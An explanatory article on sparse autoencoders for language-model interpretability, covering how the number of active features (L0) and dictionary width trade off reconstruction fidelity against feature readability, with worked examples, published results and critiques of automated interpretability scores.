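# How the sparsity of learned dictionaries affects readable features and faithful reconstruction

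## Sparse autoencoders and the number of active features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs because the dictionary entries often match concepts a person can recognise, while the raw activations rarely do. L0 is the average number of entries used per token. Researchers set L0 directly or indirectly when they train an SAE, and their choice affects both how readable the entries are and how well the rewritten activations preserve the model's behaviour.

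### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the model computes one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. Researchers often attach SAEs to the residual stream, the vector that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. In Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model, that vector has 4,096 numbers.

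Reading such a vector one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less likely to be readable, because nothing in the architecture favours them over other directions in the same space.

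The leading explanation is superposition. Each feature, meaning a concept that the model represents, has its own direction in activation space, and the model fits in more features than it has dimensions by letting those directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

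A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. When features use these nearly perpendicular directions, they interfere with each other, so when one is active, others that overlap with it appear slightly active too. Rare features cause little interference because they are seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

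Superposition goes together with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, each with its own meaning. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The hypothesis is a working assumption, and the same paper cites evidence that models represent some concepts as circles, which no single direction can capture.

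If the assumption holds, finding the features is a problem of sparse dictionary learning, which looks for a set of directions such that every activation is a weighted sum of just a few of them. Sparsity makes it possible to recover thousands of feature strengths from a much shorter vector, because very few combinations of a handful of directions will fit a given activation. Solving the problem exactly is still computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE as an approximation that needs relatively little compute, partly because it scales to billions of activations and partly because a stronger method might find features that the language model cannot use.

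### Encoder, decoder and loss

Write x for the activation at one token. The encoder computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary, and the decoder adds the entries up:

a = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Da + b

Here E and D are matrices, b is an offset that recentres the data, and c holds one bias per dictionary entry. The list a holds one strength per dictionary entry, most of which the function σ sets to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. A latent is one unit of the autoencoder. Its row of E, its bias and σ determine when it fires, and its column of D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. L0 is the number of non-zero strengths in a, averaged over tokens.

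Training adjusts the matrices and biases, over hundreds of millions or billions of activations, to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(a)

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity among the latents, weighted by a sparsity coefficient λ. Many recipes add a small extra term to revive latents that have stopped firing. Researchers hope that a small error and few active latents will make the latents readable and preserve the language model's predictions, but the standard loss has no term for either.

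To see what L0 does, suppose that x = (6, 3, 2) at the token "Canada", the biases are zero, and the dictionary contains "country" = (1, 0, 0), "North America" = (0, 1, 0) and "starts with C" = (0, 0, 1). The squared length of x is 49.

| Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Share of squared length missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| country | (6, 0, 0) | 13 | 27% |
| country, North America | (6, 3, 0) | 4 | 8% |
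| country, North America, starts with C | (6, 3, 2) | 0 | 0% |

In a real dictionary the entries outnumber the dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular and the errors do not add up this neatly. Suppose the toy dictionary also has a "Canada" latent pointing along (6, 3, 2)/7. With a strength of 7, it reconstructs x perfectly by itself, at an L0 of 1. This gives a lower loss than using the three general latents, but it may well be less useful to a reader who wants to know whether the model treats Canada as a country.

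### How training sets L0

The first SAEs for language models used an L1 penalty, in which S(a) is the sum of the strengths. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained such SAEs on the residual streams of two small Pythia models. They scored each latent by asking a language model to describe it and then predict from the description where it fires. The latents scored higher than neurons, random directions and two classical decompositions in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and nearly vanished by the last layer. Weeks later, Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Anthropic and OpenAI scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in 2024, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

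With an L1 penalty, the trainer chooses λ and then observes the resulting L0. Suppose the strengths in the "Canada" example could take whatever values minimize the loss. Setting λ = 2 would lower each strength by 1, to 5, 2 and 1, leaving all three latents active. Setting λ = 4 would lower each by 2, to 4, 1 and 0, reducing L0 from three to two. The two remaining latents would then be too weak, and the squared error would be 12, compared with 4 if they kept their full strength. This side effect is called shrinkage, and much of the later work on SAE design aimed to remove it.

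TopK removes the shrinkage by dropping the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k. With k = 2, the example keeps 6 and 3 unchanged. However, a token that carries little information gets as many latents as one that carries a lot. BatchTopK relaxes this rule by keeping the b × k largest strengths across a batch of b tokens, so "Canada" might use three latents while its neighbour uses one. After training, a single fixed threshold for all latents replaces the batch rule.

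JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold of its own, which training adjusts. A strength above the threshold passes through unchanged and anything below becomes zero. The penalty counts active latents and ignores how strong they are, so training has no reason to weaken the ones that remain. A count moves in jumps and has no useful slope, so training relies on an approximate gradient near the threshold. In the plain version, L0 again follows indirectly from λ. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, which documents Google's open dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, used a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target T:

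S(a) = (2/T)·(number of active latents − T)²

This pushes L0 up as well as down, and comes close to letting the trainer name a value.

For all of these methods except TopK, the L0 on a dictionary's label is an average over a particular set of text, and the measured value changes on other text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports L0 values of 38.3, 76.1 and 118.4 on Wikipedia articles for dictionaries labelled 36, 70 and 107 in the earlier Gemma Scope release. The differences are modest, but large enough that anyone comparing two dictionaries closely should measure L0 on their own data.

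### L0 and width

Width is the total number of latents in the dictionary, and L0 is the number active on a typical token. People describe both as the "size" of an SAE, but a trainer can change either without changing the other. Dividing L0 by width gives the share of tokens on which the average latent fires. At an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on about one token in 330 in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and on about one in 21,000 in a dictionary of about a million. A typical token still activates 50 latents, but those in the wider dictionary can be much more specialised.

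How well a dictionary reconstructs activations at a given L0 also depends on its width. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* lists a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents that captured 81.4% of the variance of the activations at a measured L0 of 76. Another for the same layer, with about 64,000 latents, captured 85.0% at an L0 of 61. A comparison by L0 alone would wrongly suggest that the smaller dictionary reconstructs better because it has more active latents.

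Among current public releases, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses TopK dictionaries trained on the residual stream, and Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU dictionaries.

| Release | Language models | Widths | L0 (target or k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, all layers | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| Gemma Scope 2, four chosen layers per model | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16k, 64k, 256k, 1m | 10, 50, 150 |
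| Qwen-Scope, dense models | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 27B | 32k to 80k | 50, 100 |
| Qwen-Scope, mixture-of-experts models | Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 32k | 50 |
| Qwen-Scope, mixture-of-experts models | Qwen3 30B, Qwen3.5 35B | 128k | 100 |

The last two rows cover models that route each token through only part of their parameters. Width and L0 rise together in these rows, so a user who finds the larger dictionary better cannot tell whether the width or the L0 made it so.

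The public model cards for Gemma Scope 2 give looser targets than the table suggests, with ranges of roughly 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150 active features for the small, medium and big settings, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the medium range and a width of 262k (listed as 256k in the table) for people looking for latents tied to a behavioural trait. Such values are typical of the field. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed the dictionaries on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing public SAEs, and found that most have fewer than 100 active features. They think this is too low, and put the right value for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at around 200 to 250.

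### Readable latents and preserved behaviour

Bricken and colleagues say a good dictionary should have readable latents, meaning that a person can say when each one fires and how it affects later computation. The latents together should also account for a substantial part of what the layer does. Researchers commonly test whether the dictionary preserves the model's behaviour by replacing the original activation with the reconstruction and recording the added loss, which is the rise in the model's next-token prediction loss.

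There were good reasons to expect readability and faithful reconstruction to conflict. A short list of active latents is easier to inspect, but it leaves out more of the activation. Cunningham and colleagues saw this effect when they edited a model's activations, latent by latent, to make its predictions match those for a slightly different sentence. Dictionaries trained with a larger sparsity coefficient could not bring the predictions as close. But good reconstruction doesn't help a reader if it takes too many latents. A dictionary with one entry for the positive and one for the negative direction of each coordinate would rebuild any activation in Qwen3-8B exactly, using at most 4,096 latents at a time, but the reader would still have only the raw coordinates to interpret. On this view, choosing L0 means deciding how much fidelity to give up for readability.

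More recent results give less support to the idea that lowering L0 makes features more readable. For dictionaries on Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved fidelity without much effect on automated interpretability scores, at least over the range they released. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that setting L0 too low makes the latents less readable. If they are right, lowering L0 to improve readability can worsen both readability and fidelity.

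Part of the difficulty is that training for sparsity favors latents like the "Canada" latent above. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one general latent, as when a separate latent for each country replaces a "country" latent. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. For example, a "starts with C" latent doesn't activate on "Canada" because the "Canada" latent already encodes that information. In feature hedging, a single latent mixes correlated features when the dictionary is too narrow or its L0 is too low to represent them separately.

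## Measuring how much of the model's behaviour a reconstruction loses

Faithfulness is easier to measure than readability because the original model's predictions serve as the correct answer. The evaluator runs the language model on held-out text and records the probability it gives to every possible next token at every position. The evaluator then runs the model on the same text again, but replaces each activation x at one layer with its reconstruction x̂. The later layers compute a second set of probabilities from x̂, and the difference between the two sets measures how much the reconstruction lost. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues did this on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about two million tokens, and excluded special tokens such as those that mark the start of a text.

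### The measures

The simplest measure is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over tokens. It ignores the model's predictions, and its size depends on the scale of the activations, which differs widely between layers. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a trivial reconstruction that always outputs the mean activation x̄:

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

E is the average over tokens and FVU is the "fraction of variance unexplained", so explained variance is 1 − FVU. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report the same ratio as normalised mean squared error in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

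The other measures compare predictions. A language model's loss at one token is −ln of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Write H_orig for the average loss with the original activations and H_sub for the average loss with the reconstructions:

added loss = H_sub − H_orig

An added loss of 0.2 means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 18%, because e^−0.2 is about 0.82.

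Added loss looks only at the token that came next. KL divergence compares the whole distribution, with p(v) for the original probability of token v and q(v) for its probability after the substitution:

KL = Σ p(v)·ln(p(v)/q(v))

Suppose the original model gives "Paris" 50%, "Lyon" 40% and "London" 10%, and the reconstruction swaps the last two probabilities. If the next word is "Paris", the added loss is zero but the KL divergence is 0.42. Added loss can also be negative at tokens where using the reconstruction improves the prediction, so positive and negative values cancel in the average. This can't happen with KL divergence because it is never negative.

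Many papers report loss recovered instead. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, use the standard definition, in which H_zero is the loss when the activation is set to zero:

loss recovered = (H_zero − H_sub) / (H_zero − H_orig)

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does as much damage as zeroing scores 0%.

### Why loss recovered flatters

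Suppose the loss is 2.0 with the original activations, 2.2 with the reconstructions and 12.0 with zeros. Loss recovered is then (12.0 − 2.2)/(12.0 − 2.0), or 98%. The denominator is very large because the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, so zeroing it greatly increases the loss. A reconstruction that raised the loss to 3.0 would still score 90%, even though it would cut the probability of the correct token by almost two thirds on average.

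The score also depends on where the dictionary is in the model. Zeroing the output of one MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, raises the loss less than zeroing the residual stream, because the contributions of the other layers remain. If zeroing the MLP output raised the loss only to 4.0, the same added loss of 0.2 would score 90% instead of 98%.

A reconstruction can recover a high percentage of the loss and still substantially damage the model. In 2024, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, substituted the reconstructions of a dictionary with 16 million latents into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss. The resulting loss matched that of a language model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in compute. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute lowered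 the loss by 0.2, adding 0.2 to the loss would be equivalent to training with 90% less compute.

Compute-equivalent loss is easier to judge than a raw difference in loss, but calculating it requires knowing how loss depends on compute for that family of models, which outside researchers often don't know. It is also an average over tokens, so a large model with a reconstruction inserted may fail on quite different tokens from a smaller model with the same loss.

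Loss recovered also varies little in current dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists BatchTopK dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, with about 64,000 latents, that recover between 96.8% and 98.9% of the loss at L0 values from 63 to 170. The unrecovered share is more informative. With the smallest amount of training and randomly selected data, it fell from 1.6% at an L0 of 86 to 1.3% at 170, a drop of almost a fifth. With a hundred times as much training, a dictionary with an L0 of 87 left 1.1% unrecovered, so in this case more training helped more than nearly doubling L0 did.

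### How error depends on width and L0

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of many widths on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula for the normalised squared error, with n for width and k for L0:

error(n, k) = exp(α + β_k·ln k + β_n·ln n + γ·ln k·ln n) + exp(ζ + η·ln k)

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second depends only on k, so it is a floor that extra width does not lower.

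For a dictionary with 2^20 latents (about a million) and an L0 of 32, ln n is 13.86 and ln k is 3.47. The two exponents come to −1.85 and −1.61, which gives 0.157 + 0.199 = 0.356. The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Width | Error at L0 = 32 | Error at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^17 (131,072) | 0.220 + 0.199 = 0.419 | 0.159 + 0.177 = 0.336 |
| 2^20 (about 1 million) | 0.157 + 0.199 = 0.356 | 0.100 + 0.177 = 0.277 |
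| 2^24 (about 17 million) | 0.100 + 0.199 = 0.299 | 0.054 + 0.177 = 0.231 |

Starting from a million latents and an L0 of 32, making the dictionary sixteen times wider lowers the error to 0.299, while quadrupling L0 instead lowers it to 0.277. Width helps more when L0 is higher, because γ is negative. Doubling the width cuts the first term by about 11% at an L0 of 32 and by about 14% at 128.

The formula holds only while k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions. Its constants apply to one layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4, on 64-token texts with every activation vector rescaled to the same length, and they will differ for other models.

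Gao and colleagues were unsure whether there would be a floor, but including one fitted their data much better. They suggested that activations may contain something other than sparse features, such as unstructured noise, which a dictionary would learn extremely slowly. But the floor is a property of the fit, not a proven limit. They point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a latent for every direction. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, which is one reason Karvonen and colleagues regard a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient.

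Activating more latents after training does not give the benefit of training with a higher L0. When Gao and colleagues activated more latents in a TopK dictionary than it was trained to use, the squared error improved slightly at first and then became much worse. The model's loss worsened less than the squared error did.

### Added loss in dictionaries from 2025 and 2026

McDougall and colleagues found that fidelity in Gemma Scope 2 improved with greater width as well as with higher L0. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues trained JumpReLU dictionaries on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, and these also generally show a lower added loss at a higher L0. For Qwen3-1.7B, the dictionaries cover the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at all 28 layers, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 and L0 targets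 of 80 and 160.

On average across layers, doubling the target L0 from 80 to 160 had only a limited effect on explained variance but generally reduced the added loss. Explained variance alone would therefore give little reason to prefer the higher L0.

The damage also varied with depth. Dictionaries on the residual stream and the MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero), then gradually improved through the rest of the network. An L0 that works well at layer 20 may therefore be too low at layer 3. He and colleagues suggest that the early layers hold simple local features and that layers 2 to 4 mix them more heavily, but they did not test this.

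The two suites disagree about which part of the model is hardest to reconstruct.

| | Qwen3-1.7B suite | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers compared | every layer | the middle of each model |
| Largest added loss | attention outputs | residual stream |
| Where the attention dictionary sits | after the final linear map of the attention part | before that map |
| Text used for the measurement | educational web pages | text like Gemma 3's pretraining data |

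The Gemma result is less surprising, because an error in the residual stream affects the combined output of all earlier layers, while an error in one attention output leaves the rest of the stream intact. He and colleagues suggest that errors in attention outputs do more harm because those outputs depend more on relations between tokens. The difference might also come from where the dictionaries are placed or from the models themselves. Nobody has yet compared the two suites under the same conditions, so for now a ranking of positions from one model family is a poor guide to another.

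Wider dictionaries did not reliably preserve more of the model's performance at a fixed L0. For attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B, dictionaries with 65,000 latents preserved performance less consistently across layers than those with 16,000. He et al. think the wider dictionaries may split and absorb more features.

### When explained variance and behaviour disagree

Explained variance counts every direction in proportion to how much the activations vary along it. The model's predictions may depend heavily on a direction with little variance. For a small error, the change in loss is approximately

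H(x̂) − H(x) ≈ g·(x̂ − x)

where g is the gradient of the loss, which measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in each direction. In the earlier "Canada" example, with x = (6, 3, 2), leaving out "starts with C" loses 8% of the squared length and leaving out "North America" loses 18%. If the next token is the answer to a spelling question, however, the smaller error does more harm.

In Qwen3-4B, He et al. found that dictionaries trained on the MLP outputs of intermediate layers explained notably less variance than those trained on attention outputs, but preserved the model's performance better.

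*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, gives figures for both measures at several values of L0. Its author trained TopK dictionaries on the middle layers of three small Pythia models. The log uses its own behaviour score, which converts directly into a percentage rise in the model's loss:

| L0 | Pythia-70M: explained variance | Pythia-70M: rise in loss | Pythia-410M: explained variance | Pythia-410M: rise in loss |
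|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81.0% | 63% | 96.1% | 73% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 42% | 96.8% | 47% |
| 32 | 89.1% | 27% | 97.4% | 28% |
| 64 | 92.2% | 16% | 97.9% | 19% |

In the larger model, raising L0 from 8 to 64 added less than two percentage points of explained variance, while the rise in loss fell from 73% to 19%. Explained variance was much higher in the larger model than in the smaller one at every L0, but its reconstructions preserved behaviour no better. At an L0 of 8, the larger model's average squared error was 161 per token, compared with 44 for the smaller model. But its activations varied about eighteen times as much, so the error was a smaller share of the total variation.

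The rises in loss are larger than they would be with more training, because the author trained each dictionary on only 10 million tokens. With 100 million tokens, the rise at an L0 of 32 fell to 10% for Pythia-70M and 8% for Pythia-410M, which reversed the order of the two models. At an L0 of 8, training on 50 million tokens cut the rise for Pythia-70M from 66% to 33%. A poor result at a low L0 may therefore be partly due to too little training.

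A single direction can dominate explained variance. In many models a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens, often the first one in the text, and these massive activations can account for almost all of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* separates the direction of greatest variance from everything else. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

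FVU ≈ (1 − w)·(FVU outside that direction)

In Qwen2.5-7B, w was about 99.9%. TopK dictionaries with an L0 of 64 explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models in the paper, dictionaries with this L0 missed between 12% and 33% of the remaining variance.

The effect is smaller in most public dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the overall unexplained share, so a dictionary reported to miss 10% of the variance would miss about 21% of the variance outside that direction. In the original Gemma Scope, the two shares were nearly equal. For Qwen-Scope, the typical ratio was 98.8, but it dropped to about 1.03 once the evaluators removed the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths. *Qwen-Scope* explains that the Qwen Team filtered out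 such activations during training, so a user who leaves them in is testing the dictionary on inputs it was not trained on. Anyone comparing explained variance across releases needs to know how each evaluator handled these activations.

### What the error contains

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions with random changes of the same size and found that the reconstructions raised the model's loss more. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological because they seemed to be in directions that mattered unusually much to the model. Random noise might do little harm, because a model could be insensitive to small changes in arbitrary directions.

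Two follow-ups from 2024, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, weakened that conclusion by changing the baseline (cited in Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*). They moved an activation along the difference between two randomly chosen activations, instead of in a random direction. Against this baseline, the extra damage from SAE errors disappeared. SAE errors still do more damage than arbitrary noise, but apparently no more than other changes along directions that real activations occupy.

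Using public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the error vector x − x̂ from the original activation x. They called the part of the error that this map predicts linear error and the remainder nonlinear error.

The "Canada" example shows why some of the error should be predictable. If a dictionary has no latent for "starts with C", its error always contains the third coordinate of x, which a linear map can copy. If the latent exists but fires on only some of the tokens it should, the error depends on when it fires, and a linear map cannot fully reproduce it.

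About half of the error vector was linearly predictable, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced this linear error but left the remaining, nonlinear error roughly constant. Raising L0 reduced the nonlinear error. At other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though Engels and colleagues had fewer dictionaries to compare there.

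For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at an L0 of about 60, the fitted curve levels off at an FVU of 0.186 as width grows. Of this remaining error, 0.122 is nonlinear and 0.064 is linear. By the same curve, a dictionary with a million latents has an FVU of about 0.22, so unlimited width would remove only a small part of its error.

Engels and colleagues ran several further tests to see whether the two parts really differ:

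- They trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability.
- They added each part back to the reconstruction and measured the model's loss. Both parts reduced the added loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error is not harmless noise.
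- They kept the dictionary and the L0 of each token but used a slower, more powerful algorithm to choose the active latents. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, while the nonlinear error barely changed.

The last result makes it unlikely that a weak encoder causes most of the nonlinear error, but it doesn't establish what does. "Nonlinear" here only means that a linear map of x failed to predict the error. The cause could be features that are not single directions, interactions between latents, or something else. For someone choosing a dictionary, the useful result is that raising L0 reduced a part of the error that extra width left mostly unchanged.

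### What an average over tokens hides

An average added loss of 0.2 could mean an added loss of 0.2 at every token. It could also mean no change at nine tokens out of ten and an added loss of 2.0 at the tenth, where the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of more than seven. A dictionary with the second pattern might be fine for studying ordinary text but useless for studying what the model does at the tokens where the loss rises.

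Errors do concentrate in this way. Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with 16,000 to a million latents and found that the larger ones mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as the smaller ones did. They excluded the first 200 tokens of every text because earlier work on Gemma Scope had found that tokens near the start are easier to reconstruct. An evaluation on short passages may therefore make a dictionary look better than it would on long documents.

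Small evaluations also give unstable averages. *Your SAE looks solved* tested each dictionary on 200 sequences, or about 51,000 tokens. For Pythia-410M at an L0 of 8, loss rose by 76% in the main experiment, with a 95% confidence interval from 62% to 95%. An interval that wide can easily hide differences between neighbouring values of L0.

The choice of text used to measure added loss matters as much as the amount. He and colleagues trained their dictionaries on instruction-tuned models, which people use for conversation, but measured added loss on educational web pages. Refusals and deceptive answers rarely occur in that text, so a low added loss there is weak evidence that a reconstruction preserves them. Anyone planning to use the dictionary in a safety audit should measure added loss and KL divergence on examples of the behaviour being audited, and look at the worst tokens as well as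 the average.

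## Scoring how readable the features are

Readability has no correct answer to compare against, so researchers measure it by collecting judgements. In the most direct method, a person reads text excerpts on which a latent fires and rates how clearly they share a single meaning. The excerpts should include weak activations as well as strong ones, and the rater should not know which dictionary the latent came from. At one minute per latent, rating a dictionary of 65,536 latents would take more than a thousand hours, so most scores for whole dictionaries come from language models.

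### The automated procedure

OpenAI researchers published the first widely used scoring method in 2023, for neurons. According to Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 read five excerpts on which a neuron fired strongly and described what they had in common. Given only this description, it then predicted how strongly the neuron would fire, from 0 to 10, at every token of new text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

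Predicting every token is expensive, so in 2024 the research group EleutherAI replaced it with a yes-or-no question about each text, which gives a detection score. This change and a switch to open models cut the cost of scoring 1.5 million latents from about $200,000 to about $1,300.

Karvonen and colleagues use a detection score in SAEBench. For each of 1,000 latents sampled from a dictionary, the procedure works as follows:

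1. Run the language model and the SAE on two million tokens of text. Collect the excerpts on which the latent fires most strongly, and sample others with probability proportional to its strength.
2. Mark the tokens where the latent fires and ask a language model for a short description.
3. Build a test set of 14 texts, with two of the strongest activations, two sampled in proportion to strength, and ten random texts.
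4. Shuffle the texts, remove the marks, and ask a language model acting as judge which of them should activate the latent, given only the description.
5. Score the latent by how accurate the judge's answers are.

EleutherAI found that such judgements correlate with human ones. But an average accuracy of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because if the latent fires on none of the ten random texts, a judge that answers "no" to all 14 texts is right 71% of the time. Random baselines can also score nearly as well as trained dictionaries.

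### Precision and recall

A description can also score well when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature from the 2023 OpenAI work that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" still earned a high score. The invented example below shows how this can happen in a detection test with 14 texts. The last three columns show the judge's results, each with a different description.

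| Test texts | Latent | "stop" | "don't stop" | "don't stop" or "can't stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 with "don't stop" | fires | 2 hits | 2 hits | 2 hits |
| 2 with "can't stop" | fires | 2 hits | 2 misses | 2 hits |
| 10 random texts | silent | 10 correct | 10 correct | 10 correct |
| **Accuracy on these 14** | | **100%** | **86%** | **100%** |
| 6 with other uses of "stop" | silent | 6 false alarms | 6 correct | 6 correct |
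| **Accuracy on all 20** | | **70%** | **90%** | **100%** |

Recall is the share of the latent's activating texts that the description correctly predicts. Precision is the share of the predicted texts that activate the latent. Over all 20 texts, the description "stop" has a recall of 100% but a precision of 40%, because only four of the ten texts it predicts activate the latent. "Don't stop" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%.

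The 14-text test cannot distinguish the loose description from the exact one, because ten random texts are unlikely to contain the word "stop". Adding near misses such as "bus stop" would show the difference, but the evaluator has to find or write them for every latent.

Gao and colleagues warn that this failure becomes more severe as latents get sparser and more specific, which complicates comparisons between values of L0. At a fixed width, lowering L0 makes the average latent fire less often, so random texts are less likely to reveal that its description is too broad. The latent's score can therefore rise without any improvement in how well people understand it.

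### Why dense latents can look easy to explain

Latents that fire on most texts can also score well with uninformative descriptions. Suppose a latent fires on 95% of texts and its description is "any text". A judge that always answers "yes" will be right about the four texts chosen because the latent fires on them and, on average, about 9.5 of the ten random ones, for an accuracy of 96%. If the latent fired on only half of all texts, the same answers would be right 64% of the time.

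Gao and colleagues saw this in a dictionary for GPT-2 small with only 2,048 latents and an L0 of 512. The average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, and many fired far more often. They were easy to explain on average because the measure recorded only whether a latent fired. If a latent fires on almost every token, any information it carries must be in how strongly it fires. An evaluator should therefore check firing rates before comparing average scores, and report very dense latents separately.

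### Weak activations

Even for latents that fire rarely, a yes-or-no test mostly covers the strongest activations. Suppose a latent fires at strength 20 on ten texts about chess and at strength 1 on 90 texts with no obvious theme. Sampling in proportion to strength picks a chess text 69% of the time, and the texts with the strongest activations are all about chess. "Chess" will therefore look like a good description, even though it is wrong for 90% of the texts that activate the latent.

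Gao and colleagues reported that a large fraction of randomly chosen activations, especially in their GPT-4 dictionaries, did not yet have a single clear meaning. They found that TopK helps, because it sets many small activations to zero.

Zhang and Wang replace the yes-or-no question with a ranking. The judge sees three texts, one each from the high, middle and low parts of the latent's activation range, and ranks them by activation using only the description. Random guessing gets the full order right one time in six. To compare methods, they created 80 artificial features with known strong, medium and zero activations. Each had a correct description and another that swapped strong and medium. The ranking method scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. The yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22, since both descriptions predict firing on the same texts.

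### Latents that stay silent on matching text

Someone who finds a readable latent for harmful requests will probably assume that it fires on most harmful requests. Examples of the latent firing can't confirm this, and random test texts rarely help because few of them contain a harmful request.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested the assumption directly. For each latent, they took 15 short excerpts on which it fired and asked GPT-4.1 mini to write ten new texts like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

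They deliberately left out the written description. When a latent doesn't fire on a text that fits its description, the description may be too broad, as with "stop", or the latent may be failing to fire where it should. Working from the examples makes the first explanation much less likely.

The main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with a million latents and an L0 of 107. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Across all the latents tested, the correlation between sensitivity and the interpretability score was only 0.24.

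Human raters then checked whether the new texts were good imitations, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate latents to be indistinguishable from the known examples, compared with 83% of real examples. The raters included at least one author and judged only 102 texts in total, but the similar percentages suggest that when a latent didn't activate on a new text, the problem was usually the latent rather than the text. Feature absorption is one known cause of such failures.

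These figures cover only about a fifth of the dictionary. Of 10,000 sampled latents, Tian and colleagues kept 2,061, excluding those that fired fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and those that often stopped firing when the excerpt was shortened. An auditor looking for rare behaviour may care most about the excluded latents.

### Mixed meanings and duplicates

A latent can score highly even if it has more than one meaning. If a latent fires on both "Socrates" and "Los Angeles", a description that names both can predict its behaviour perfectly. Zhang and Wang argue that automated scores measure whether someone can put a latent's meanings into words, however many there are.

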